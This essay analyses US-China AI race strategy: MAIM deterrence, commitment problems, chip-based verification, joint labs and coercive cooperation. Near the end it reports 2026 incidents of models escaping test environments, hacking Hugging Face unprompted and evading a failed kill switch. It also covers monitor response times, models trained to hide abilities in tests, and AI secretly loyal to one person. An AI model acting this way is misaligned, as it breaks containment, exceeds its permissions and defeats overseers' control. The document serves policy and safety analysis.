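In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) divides the argument for MAIM into three claims. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) He gives each a probability, assuming the ones before it are true:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence: about 70 percent.
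2. China will respond with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months: about 60 percent.
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a third world war: about 60 percent.

Multiplying these gives a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as its supporters expect. Delaney calls this the chance of slowing AI by at least six months, but his second claim already includes such a delay. By his numbers, the chance of that much delay is 70 percent of 60 percent, or 42 percent. The table shows the possible outcomes and what each would mean for a coercive offer.

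| Outcome | Chance | Effect on the offer |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 30% | China sees little reason to accept, unless events prove it wrong |
| China expects it but doesn't cause a serious delay | 28% | The leader can make its offer |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States backs down | 25% | The leader has no decisive advantage to bargain with |
| China causes a serious delay and the United States continues | 17% | The two countries may go to war |

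On these estimates, the strategy goes roughly as planned in 28 percent of cases, plus any in which American progress takes China by surprise. These are one person's guesses, and a six-month delay wouldn't erase the two-year lead that Aschenbrenner hopes for. Still, a 17 percent chance that the United States continues after a serious attack is a very high risk for a strategy meant to provide security. The leader would also need every capable rival to hold back, and Delaney adds that Russia may have more reason to attack than China does, because it has no other way to compete in AI.

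### Why a rival might hold back

China might not notice the danger in time. According to Delaney, more influential people in China than in the United States doubt that today's kind of AI can lead to superintelligence. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND's Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see the competition as gradual and think using AI widely matters as much as having the best models. He shares much of this view and expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment would let one country dominate the rest. If he is right, China has less reason to attack, but the United States also never reaches the point where it could make its offer.

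Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert as American ones. They also say that most projections put months or years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks this transition could take only days or weeks.

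Even an alert government might not know when to act. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* points out that deterrence normally needs a clearly communicated red line. A nuclear attack is an obvious one, but the United States could add data centres and automate research gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford also doubts that MAIM can imitate nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can also deter. No country has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what would make it retaliate.

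China might also doubt that an attack would work. Mazarr thinks neither country could hit the hundreds of AI targets in the other without using nuclear weapons, and that a country that reached superintelligence quickly enough could prevent the attack. But Hendrycks and Khoja think data centres are vulnerable because they are huge, give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground. Whether an attack would work depends largely on how much damage China needs to do. It would have to destroy hundreds of sites to end American AI development, but it might delay the best models by hitting the few largest data centres or stopping the supply of some essential part.

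Fear of escalation seems to me the strongest reason to hold back.

Nuclear-armed states have so far avoided major wars with each other, and Delaney notes that the United States probably couldn't tell whether a long-range Chinese missile carried a nuclear warhead. Suppose an attack has a 70 percent chance of working and a 5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, which the rival counts as a loss of 1,000. The risk of nuclear war lowers the attack's expected value by 50, to zero, so the rival should accept the offer even if it trusts the leader very little. If the chance of nuclear war is 2 percent, the attack is worth 30, and the rival should accept only if it is more than 50 percent sure that the leader will keep its word.

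These calculations apply to an open attack. Secret sabotage lowers the rival's payoff much less, and if it fails and no one traces it, the rival can still accept the offer later. Suppose sabotage lowers the rival's payoff by 2 and has a 10 percent chance of preserving the balance. Even a rival that trusted the leader completely would gain by trying, because a 10 percent chance of getting 100 instead of 60 is worth 4. Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide may also do less damage. But a leader should probably expect a long campaign of hacking and sabotage, even if the rival never attacks openly.

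### Could the rival refuse without attacking?

In the 1940s, the Soviet Union built its own bomb rather than accept American terms or attack the United States. China could make a similar choice. Mueller suggests that it might be content to let the Americans reach advanced AI first, steal what it could of their research and then use the technology more effectively. Sabotage would hinder this plan by delaying the research that China hoped to copy. If China thought it had a 50 percent chance of restoring the balance by catching up, and would lose little by trying, this option would be worth 50 to it. It would then refuse the offer unless it was more than five sixths sure that the leader would keep its word, and it would have no need to attack.

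The political scientist James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks a nuclear-armed rival could hold out even after falling far behind. He compares conflict before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome, and a government whose survival was at stake would care a great deal. Fearon therefore expects advanced AI to give a country only limited power to coerce China or the United States.

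Fearon suggests that if the leader developed excellent missile defences, a rival could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the leader's cities, much as criminals smuggle drugs. This would be a terrifying way to restore deterrence, but it wouldn't require the rival to start a war.

Fearon's argument implies that the leader faces a dilemma. If its rival believes that nuclear weapons will still protect it, the rival can refuse the offer. If the leader convinces the rival that this protection will end, the rival has a much stronger reason to attack before it does. The leader can avoid this dilemma only if the rival is convinced too late to act, or is too afraid of war to attack even when it expects to lose its independence.

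### Could the leader make an attack less attractive?

Mueller describes three ways to discourage preventive attacks, and each changes a different part of the inequality. The leader can protect its data centres and factories, which makes an attack less likely to work. It can threaten to retaliate, which increases the harm the rival expects to suffer if it attacks. Or it can reassure and reward its rival, which makes accepting the offer more attractive.

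Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for whatever the leader has left exposed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) nevertheless recommends making the American AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, which would give a rival less reason to try one. The paper presents this as a way to avoid disaster whichever country is ahead, not as a plan for winning the race. Mazarr would combine resilience with formal American and Chinese commitments not to attack each other's AI projects, because he fears that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

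Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavily protecting AI projects could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. A resilient industry would be reassuring if the United States had also given up on dominating China. But if the United States still planned to make a coercive offer, China would see each new underground data centre as a sign that its time to attack was running out.

Retaliation has a similar drawback, since the forces that could punish an attack could also start one. Rewards are less threatening, and a leader could offer some long before its advantage was complete. In the inequality, if an attack is worth 50, the trust needed to prevent it falls from 83 percent to 63 percent when the value of the deal rises from 60 to 80. The rival would still need good reason to believe that the leader would keep its promises once nobody could force it to.

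## Could the leader make its promises believable, or offer something better?

Aschenbrenner wants the United States to promise not to interfere in China's affairs, but only once the United States is strong enough to break that promise at will. China would have to decide years earlier whether to believe it. A promise is hard to believe if the promiser will later be free to break it, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

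### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why rational governments sometimes fail to reach one. They may misjudge each other, because each has reason to misrepresent its strength and determination. Or they may fail to make a deal that both like, because one of them would have reason to break it later.

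Fearon showed how this can happen when one side is growing stronger. Suppose a leader and a rival dispute a territory that yields benefits worth 1 a year. Both value each year's benefits 10 percent less than the previous year's, so the territory is worth 10 in total. If the rival fights now, it has a 50 percent chance of winning the whole territory, but the war does it damage worth 1 whether it wins or loses, so fighting is worth 4 to it.

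If the rival waits, the leader can give it at most 1 this year, the value of the whole territory. From next year the leader will be stronger and will demand as much as it can without making the rival fight.

| Leader's chance of winning a war next year | Rival's share from then on | Value of waiting | Value of fighting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35% | 4.15 | 4 |
| 60% | 30% | 3.7 | 4 |
| 75% | 15% | 2.35 | 4 |
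| 90% | 0% | 1 | 4 |

An equal split forever would be worth 5 to each side, and both would prefer it to war. But the leader could get more by breaking the agreement next year, and the rival knows this. So the rival fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even though it doesn't expect the leader to attack.

This can happen even if the leader isn't unusually greedy. Fearon's example is Russia before the First World War. Germany and Austria-Hungary feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and Russia might have wanted to promise that it wouldn't. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making, because once Russia was stronger, Austria-Hungary would have had to give way and Russia would have been drawn into taking advantage. Powell (2006) found the same mechanism behind several kinds of war, in which a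 large, rapid shift in power makes bargaining break down.

A decisive strategic advantage would be about as large a shift in power as possible. A country that breaks a treaty today can expect to lose trade and military cooperation. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that other countries couldn't impose such a penalty on a state that dominated them all. As the leader grows stronger, its rival therefore needs the promise more, while other countries become less able to enforce it.

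Fearon also suggested that a state growing stronger can remedy this problem by giving away or limiting some of its new power, which may save it from being attacked. European states once did something similar when they let their neighbours gain territory to balance their own gains. Most ways of making the leader's promise believable also require the leader to give something up.

### What would make a promise of restraint believable?

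*Demonstrating Restraint*, by Liam Patell of the research group GovAI and Oliver Guest of IAPS, examines how the United States could commit to not threatening other countries' survival, even if its AI made this easy. They recommend considering such a commitment for America's own benefit, since a war with China would be terrible even if the United States won.

Their model has two possible American governments, one restrained and one aggressive, and the rival can't tell which it faces. Both would promise restraint, because both want to avoid an attack while they are still vulnerable. The aggressive one would then wait until it was dominant and break its word. A promise therefore reassures the rival only if even an aggressive government would lose more by breaking it than it could gain from domination.

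Public promises probably wouldn't be believable. Breaking one would damage the country's reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for deceiving an adversary, and foreign governments might no longer be able to. Spending money to show good intentions doesn't help either. An aggressive government would spend just as readily, since it has even more to gain from preventing an attack. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about costs that the United States could recover only by keeping its word.

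Governments also change. The government that makes the promise may mean it, but a later president may not, or power may change the people who hold it. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival that trusts the present government holds back only if

chance that the leader turns aggressive × loss from being dominated ≤ cost of a preventive war

If the rival considers domination five times as bad as war, it attacks unless it puts the chance of being dominated below about 20 percent. The United States restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China in 2022 and loosened the restrictions in December 2025, so a Chinese official could reasonably doubt that any American policy would last for decades.

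This model assumes that the rival is sure the United States will become dominant and that a war would stop it. If the rival thinks American dominance is only 50 percent likely, the threshold rises from 20 to 40 percent. If it also expects to lose 40 in a war, the threshold rises to 80 percent. Patell and Guest think real governments would be uncertain in this way, so modest reassurance might be enough. The promise also might not have to last forever if the rival expected to catch up.

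### What could the United States do now?

Patell and Guest suggest several measures that need no major technical breakthrough, plus one that depends on new chip hardware. They expect each to be too weak on its own but think a combination might work.

| Measure | What it would show a rival | Cost to the United States | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | What the government wants now, and whether this is changing | Small | Words are cheap, and say little about how a dominant state would behave |
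| AI trained to respect other countries' sovereignty | American AI should refuse to help dominate them | Some lost military uses | Training is unreliable, and anyone with the model itself can remove its refusals cheaply |
| Strict rules for government use of AI | Officials would need to follow a recorded process to remove a safeguard | Slower work | The rules add only a little friction |
| Officials with a record of restraint | The people in charge dislike using force | Fewer candidates to choose from | They may leave office or change their minds |
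| More oversight of secret weapons programmes | Congress would know about new AI weapons | Less secrecy | The change could itself suggest that alarming weapons are coming |
| A larger role for Congress in starting wars | A president could not easily attack alone | Slower decisions | A president could use exceptions for short or secret operations |
| Chips that block certain AI capabilities | American AI could not do specific dangerous work | Lost research | Harmless-looking research can still lead to weapons |

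The wording of a law on starting wars would matter a great deal. A bill proposed in 2014 would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. An AI-designed attack might take an afternoon and involve no soldiers, so the bill might not have covered it. The president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about secret operations before they start, but exceptions could keep most members uninformed indefinitely.

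### Deposits, shields and automatic penalties

Patell and Guest also discuss three much more drastic mechanisms, which they consider politically unrealistic today.

**The leader could offer AI chips as a deposit.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. If it broke its promise by attacking a rival, the host country could immediately seize or destroy the chips, which would make the promise more believable. However, the United States would have to trust the host.

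The deposit might be too small, because what is a fortune today could be trivial to a country with superintelligence. An aggressive United States might also take the chips back by force, though it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. A leader that controls chipmaking could also replace the chips more easily than anyone else, so it might need to deposit lithography machines or fabs as well.

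**Weapons that can only defend.** In the 1980s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons with built-in limits that prevent their use in a first strike. A missile might disable itself on entering a rival's airspace, or a weapon might fire only after detecting an attack. If such weapons made up enough of the American arsenal, they would show that the United States couldn't start a war successfully. It would lose the option of striking first, even in a crisis.

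The rival would have to be sure that nobody could remove the limits or secretly build weapons without them. Both sides would have reason to fool the sensors. The United States might fake an attack on itself to unlock its weapons, while the rival might hide a real attack to keep them locked. A limit based on location would be harder to fool, because it depends only on where the weapon is. But a location limit on missiles wouldn't stop a cyberattack.

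**Automatic penalties.** A device could cut the power to important American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a roughly similar design, in which a complaint about a serious violation would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. An automatic penalty would show that the United States couldn't escape punishment by intimidating everyone who might impose it. But the United States would have to accept the risk of a false alarm, perhaps one its rival had deliberately caused. It might also get around the penalty by training new AI on computers without the device.

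The hardest case Patell and Guest consider is a rival certain that the United States will become dominant and will want to use its dominance. They think the United States might still reassure such a rival, but only by combining extensive policy work with technical breakthroughs. Even a perfect lock on today's AI might not be enough, since that AI could help build a successor without one.

If the United States succeeded in making itself unable to dominate China, it could no longer hint that it might do so if China refused its terms. It could still withhold chips, trade or medicines, but that is much milder pressure. To keep the harsher threat, it would need a mechanism that protected China only while China kept to the deal. Somebody would have to judge whether China was doing so, and if that was the United States, China would have little reason to trust the mechanism.

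### Could chips enforce a deal?

Many of these ideas require a rival to know what the leader's AI is doing without learning its secrets. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose building this ability into AI chips. Their design would work roughly as follows:

1. A sealed case contains the AI chip and a second, smaller processor that sees all the data going in and out.
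2. The small processor records facts about the work, such as how much computation a training run used, and signs them with a secret digital key.
3. Processors on many chips combine their records into a simple statement, such as "this model used less than the agreed amount of computation". Other countries can check the signature without seeing the model.
4. If someone tries to open the case, it erases the key. It might also destroy the AI chip by blowing tiny fuses.

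The chips could report on their work, or they could block uses that break agreed rules. In one version, the small processor needs a software update every three months, and the AI chip stops working without it. If several countries had to sign each update, no country could change the rules alone.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how states might use these chips to share power. A leader could put its best model on a rival's chips. The rival could use the model privately but not copy or alter it, and the leader could not take it back. This would solve part of the commitment problem in Aschenbrenner's deal, because the leader could deliver some of the promised benefits before it became dominant. The rival would still need enough chips to run the model widely.

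Each side could also hold a veto over much of the other's AI computing. Aarne and Petrie compare this to the mutual sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, but without the physical attacks. The weaker side could use its veto to make the leader slow down or share technology.

Leaders and rivals would probably want different guarantees. A leader would prefer to promise only that it won't threaten anyone's survival, since it could then keep its technological advantage. A rival might fear that the leader would eventually invent a weapon the promise didn't cover. The rival would do better to demand a guaranteed balance of power while it still had something to bargain with.

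A dominant chipmaker could easily put these devices in most new chips, but would struggle to persuade anyone that they contained no backdoor. Each side could supply one small processor per chip, and the chip would shut down if the two processors' results differed. In Aarne and Petrie's illustration, this raises the security system's cost from 5 to 10 percent of the chip's price. Inspectors could also take finished chips apart. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip if there were 1,000 of them, and a better than 99 percent chance if there were 5,000.

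Nobody has yet built the full system. Some AI chips can already encrypt their work and prove certain facts about how they are set up, but Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that strong physical protection and sophisticated checks could take several years to develop. They also name some problems that better cases wouldn't solve:

- A developer can train a model to hide its abilities in a test, so a chip might certify a dangerous model as harmless.
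- A chip can't tell whether someone is searching for a software flaw in order to fix it or exploit it.
- Countries that make their own chips could gradually leave the agreement by making ordinary ones again.

Older chips are a problem too, since inspectors would need to find and register any large stocks of them. The most dangerous failure would be for one country to secretly find a way to disable the rules on its own chips, because it could then race ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie accept that even the possibility of this might make many governments reject enforced rules. Chips that only report, without enforcing rules, would be safer in this respect, because either side could stop complying as soon as it caught the other cheating.

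### What is "coercive cooperation"?

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler suggests that a country could pressure its rival to accept an arrangement that made both of them secure, instead of demanding concessions. He imagines that advanced AI could design and build defensive weapons on an enormous scale, along with ways to check that they were only defensive. Neither country could then conquer the other, so neither would have to rely on the other's good intentions.

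He illustrates the choice with a table of payoffs. In each cell, country A's payoff comes first.

| | B cooperates | B seeks domination |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **A seeks domination** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

Drexler gives dominating the other country a payoff only 5 higher than cooperating with it, because he expects AI to produce so much wealth that taking the other side's share would add little. If both countries seek domination, each might gain or lose about 100, and neither can know which.

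If a country thinks it has a 50 percent chance of winning, a race is worth 0 on average, far less than 95. The country would need a better than 97.5 percent chance to prefer the race. Drexler thinks no country could be that confident until very late, if ever.

Even so, the payoffs in the table don't guarantee cooperation. If B cooperates, A gets 100 by seeking domination and only 95 by cooperating. If B seeks domination, A loses 100 by cooperating and does better on average by racing. Each country therefore has a reason to seek domination whatever the other does. To change this, they need to be able to catch cheating. Suppose A's cheating leads to an even race if B discovers it in time, and to domination by A if not. Then A does better by cooperating as long as B has more than a 5 percent chance of discovering the cheating in time.

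That very low figure depends on valuing cooperation at 95. Drexler admits that his numbers may leave out the satisfaction of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred territory. A government that valued cooperation at only 50 would prefer a race if its chance of winning was above 75 percent, and it would cheat unless its chance of getting caught was above 50 percent.

Drexler thinks governments race partly because they don't realise that mutual defence is possible, and partly because their armed forces have spent so long planning to win. He would rely on the dangers of the race and ordinary diplomacy to put pressure on them. He prefers warnings to threats. "If we both keep racing, either of us could be destroyed" is a warning because neither side has to create the danger on purpose.

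This avoids the worst part of Aschenbrenner's offer, since China could accept and still defend itself. China could also put the same pressure on the United States. But the country receiving the offer may still be unable to refuse it. Drexler writes that a country that understood the plan and rejected it would be signalling possible hostility, and that its rival would naturally respond by arming faster. A government that distrusted the plan could easily take this to mean "accept or we will arm against you". The country making the offer would also have helped create the race that made refusal so dangerous.

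The larger weakness is that these defensive systems don't exist. Some of them could also increase the danger before both countries are protected. Thousands of interceptors would protect the United States from a Chinese attack, but they would also stop China from retaliating after an American one. Both countries would have to build their defences at a similar pace and let each other check them. If only one had the necessary AI and factories, it would first have to help its rival catch up.

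Drexler's *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* accepts that countries will keep competing for now and proposes that they plan for a late change of course. He expects the growing danger to make them willing to change, and he hopes AI will make the change fast. He warns that if one country became confident of winning, its rival might strike first. The change would therefore have to come late enough for the technology to work but before any country was clearly winning, and there may be no such moment.

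### Would it be better to agree before anyone is ahead?

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib want the United States and China to agree much earlier. *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025) compares the competition to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot in the head. Running might make sense for someone who starts nine and a half miles ahead, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

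They accept that an AI race might have momentum, so that each step ahead is worth more than the last. This gives a country with a large lead more reason to race, but when two countries are nearly level, each gains little from a small step, especially if the other can match it. Each side also gives up only a chance of dominating if they agree early, while a leader that agrees late gives up dominance it has almost achieved.

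Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race is especially dangerous. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he warns that it would force both sides to abandon caution. He concludes that the United States needs a longer lead, which works only if the country can pull ahead without provoking an attack. Goldstein and Salib conclude that both countries should stop racing, a solution that depends on neither side cheating.

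The United States and China could end the race without stopping AI development. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, think a ban is hopeless because both countries want AI for medicine, science and economic growth. A model is software, though, so a leader can give a rival a copy at almost no cost, and the rival catches up at once. They propose a joint laboratory, formed from a leading American developer and a leading Chinese one, that would make the best model in the world and give each country its own version.

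The danger is that one country might secretly build something better. Goldstein and Salib would give the joint laboratory the best researchers and the largest stock of chips in the world. Each country would then need to know only that no secret project had overtaken the laboratory, and would not have to inspect every smaller project. The largest projects should also be the hardest to hide, though a software breakthrough might let a smaller one get ahead.

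Including chips makes this proposal a much larger concession for the United States than sharing software alone. Goldstein and Salib want the United States and China to divide the computing power for running models roughly equally, because a country with few chips can run few copies. If the United States had 11 times as much of this computing power as China, it would have to hand over about 45 percent of its own. An American government that expected its lead in chips to grow would probably refuse, and China would probably reject a deal that fixed its present share permanently. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, saw little sign in June of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries.

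### Is it too easy to break out?

The main objection to early agreements, made by Aschenbrenner, is that each country would expect the other to cheat, because either could break out and win before the other had time to respond.

Aarne and Petrie tested this objection with a simple model in which two countries can either keep to an agreement, which preserves the present balance, or go back to racing. A race might end in a catastrophe for both, such as war or uncontrollable AI. They conclude that an agreement could be stable if winning is worth at most 1.5 times as much as the present balance, the first to cheat has at most a 75 percent chance of winning, and the risk of catastrophe is at least 10 percent.

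A simplified version shows how much depends on these numbers. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, a country does better by keeping to the agreement when

chance of winning × value of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe) < value of the present balance

The table shows how high the risk of catastrophe must be to discourage cheating.

| Cheater's chance of winning | If winning is worth 1.5 times the present balance | If it is worth 3 times |
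|---|---|---|
| 50% | No risk needed | 33% |
| 75% | 11% | 56% |
| 90% | 26% | 63% |
| 99% | 33% | 66% |

A strong desire to dominate makes an agreement even harder to keep than easy breakout does. A government fairly content with the present balance might keep its word even if cheating was almost sure to work, as long as it thought a race had a one-in-three chance of ending in disaster. A government that badly wanted to dominate might cheat even at poor odds.

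These figures assume that the other side will keep the agreement. If a government thinks its rival is about to cheat, it has a strong reason to cheat first. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) published an argument that the danger is greater for the United States, because American courts would make American companies obey a treaty while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure its own people ignored it. Chips that reported on their own use would help, since neither country would have to rely on the other's courts.

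Such chips would have to reveal cheating quickly. Aarne and Petrie think that with nearly immediate reporting, a cheater might have only hours before the other side responded, and they doubt that would be enough to win. Without such reporting, how much warning other countries get depends largely on what the cheater needs. If it needs many more chips, they can watch it spend years ordering lithography machines and building fabs. But if better software on its existing chips is enough, it might get most of the way to winning before anyone outside the data centre noticed.

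## What could go wrong even if everyone accepted?

Even if China accepted the American terms, stopped its most advanced AI projects and let inspectors into its data centres, two dangers would remain. The United States would have by far the most capable AI in the world without having fought a war, but it could lose control of that AI. A few Americans could also use the AI to take over the United States, and then the countries that had accepted its terms. Katzke and Futerman count both among the dangers of racing.

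### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Max Tegmark thinks the winner would probably lose control. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), his critique of Amodei's entente, he contrasts an arms race, which leaves the winner better off than the loser, with a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either one finishes. He thinks the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a suicide race. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people. His argument has three steps:

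1. If the United States and its allies develop AI as fast as they can, China will almost certainly do the same, and both will neglect safety to try to win.
2. AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it.
3. Whichever country finishes first will therefore probably lose control of its AI, which will then take power from both governments.

Most of the disagreement is about the second step. Tegmark points out that safety training mostly teaches a model not to say harmful things, which he compares to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. He also expects the first AGI to combine a language model with memory, programming tools and other software. In 2024, he thought research on controlling such combinations had barely begun.

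He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He didn't accept commercial secrecy as an excuse, because even a company that lost the race would want the winner's AI to be under control and should therefore be happy to share its plan. This is a good reply unless the plan would also make AI more useful, in which case a company might want to keep it from competitors.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei agree that AI could take over, but they expect developers to prevent it. A commenter on Tegmark's essay thought the real disagreement was over whether losing control is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. Suppose racing raises the chance of losing control from 10 to 25 percent and lowers the chance of permanent rule by a foreign dictatorship from 50 to 30 percent. Racing is then worth it unless losing control is more than a third worse than the dictatorship. These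 numbers are invented, and they leave out the chance that the winning country becomes a dictatorship itself.

Tegmark would have governments approve AI roughly as they approve medicines and aircraft. Companies could develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular goals such as driving cars or finding new drugs, at full speed. Anyone who wanted to build AGI would first have to quantify the risk, as nuclear reactor builders do. (Tegmark says the current limit for a reactor is a one-in-a-million chance of a meltdown each year.) He expects the United States and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest, then to start "jointly strong-arming the rest of the world" into following them.

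Tegmark's plan therefore also ends with coercion, by two countries instead of one. The other countries would have to give up something that he thinks nobody can use safely, so they would lose much less by accepting than by submitting to a dominant United States. But the plan needs a clear line between tools and AGI, which is hard to draw when a general-purpose model that people use as a programming tool can also break into computers.

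### Would a longer lead make AI safer?

Aschenbrenner's answer to this danger is a two-year lead, which, unlike a two-month lead, would leave room for a six-month safety delay. The leader could also move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it safer. In a close race, new weapons might keep upsetting the military balance, which would leave the leader's government even less time for safety.

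If China gave in, the United States could in principle take as long as it liked. But the offer would come late in the race, when the United States might already have gone through much of the dangerous period.

How much time a lead provides depends on how the leader gets it. Suppose both countries are on course to reach superintelligence in 2030, and the leader is willing to wait until just before its rival gets there.

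| How the leader gets ahead | Leader could finish | Rival could finish | Leader can wait until |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | 2030 | 2030 | 2030 |
| It invents better chips and speeds up by two years | 2028 | 2030 | 2030 |
| It cuts off the rival's chips and delays it by two years | 2030 | 2032 | 2032 |

Better chips and a cutoff both produce a two-year lead, but only the cutoff gives the leader longer to prepare for superintelligence. A leader with better chips could spend 2028 to 2030 studying AI that was nearly superintelligent, which might teach it more than two years with weaker models would. But it gets this benefit only if it stops in 2028. If it continues, superintelligence arrives two years earlier, after less safety research. And if its rival speeds up in response, the leader can't wait until 2030.

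A leader that wants to dictate terms needs its lead to build the weapons and fabs that would make its advantage decisive, as well as to work on safety. While its rival is still in the race, each month the leader spends on safety leaves less time to build them and makes its offer easier to refuse. The leader would therefore have a reason to hurry even if no one was close behind.

### Did AI companies slow down in 2026?

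In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some of their safeguards reduced. The models got out of their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* says that nobody had told them to attack it. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reported that the models picked Hugging Face because it might have material they could use to complete the test. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed hacks by their models, though those developers had given their models internet access, sometimes by accident.

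On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had "critical" hacking abilities. The company's safety rules required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company said its new security requirements had caused great cost and delay.

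Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the "critical" rating. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still planned to release it, with stronger safeguards.

On 20 September, another OpenAI research model escaped from a restricted training environment after finding a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into the numbers computers use. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that the company's kill switch had also failed. OpenAI again stopped training its most powerful models. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that this pause had ended on 1 October and that it could now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

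Not all safety measures use up much of a lead. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it watches. A developer that monitored everything would then need 1.2 times as much compute to do the same work. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation of China's lag, the cost is

ln(1.2) ÷ ln(13.5) = 0.07 years

The developer falls behind by a little under four weeks, once, and then keeps pace. Even a two-month lead would cover that.

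Monitoring may be too slow, though. In August, OpenAI aimed to alert its staff within 30 minutes of its system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work if they couldn't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) suggests that advanced AI might do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day. At that speed, it would do between 30 hours' and 15 days' worth of thinking in an hour.

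The pauses show that a company will sometimes accept a delay in the middle of a race, though Tegmark's first step might suggest otherwise. But OpenAI acted only after its models had broken out of a test, and another model escaped a month after the company announced the new precautions. Each pause lasted about two weeks, and the six-month delay that Aschenbrenner has in mind would be 13 times as long. OpenAI also had strong competitors throughout, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what a developer with a two-year lead would do. In August, a rule that OpenAI had adopted in advance required it to slow down, and such rules may matter more than the size of a lead.

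Amodei's latest proposals for pacing AI development would make delays compulsory. He proposed in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that leading developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A single wait would use up a two-month lead but at most an eighth of a two-year lead. An American law could stop one American company from overtaking another during the wait, but it couldn't stop a Chinese company from doing so.

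OpenAI also wants companies and governments to pace development together. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. After the August pause, Sam Altman said that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News. The leaders of two rival companies are asking for common rules, which suggests they don't expect to be able to slow down for long by themselves.

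### How could a small group use AI to seize power?

Anyone who wants to stage a coup today needs soldiers to take part and officials to keep working afterwards. Many of them might refuse, which protects even countries whose leaders would like more power. Forethought thinks AI could remove this protection in three ways.

A leader could openly insist on obedience. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots, and the head of state demands that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. When the two conflict, the robots sometimes carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might have refused.

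The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might replace its engineers with AI that obeys only him, then order it to make the next generation secretly loyal to him too. Each generation would pass the loyalty on, until the army bought robots that ran on one of these models. The army's inspectors might miss it because their own AI was weaker than the company's, or because they couldn't examine the model's inner workings. Forethought says the deception developers can train into models today is basic and easy to discover, and that detection will improve as well. The danger is greatest when one developer is far ahead of everyone who might inspect its work.

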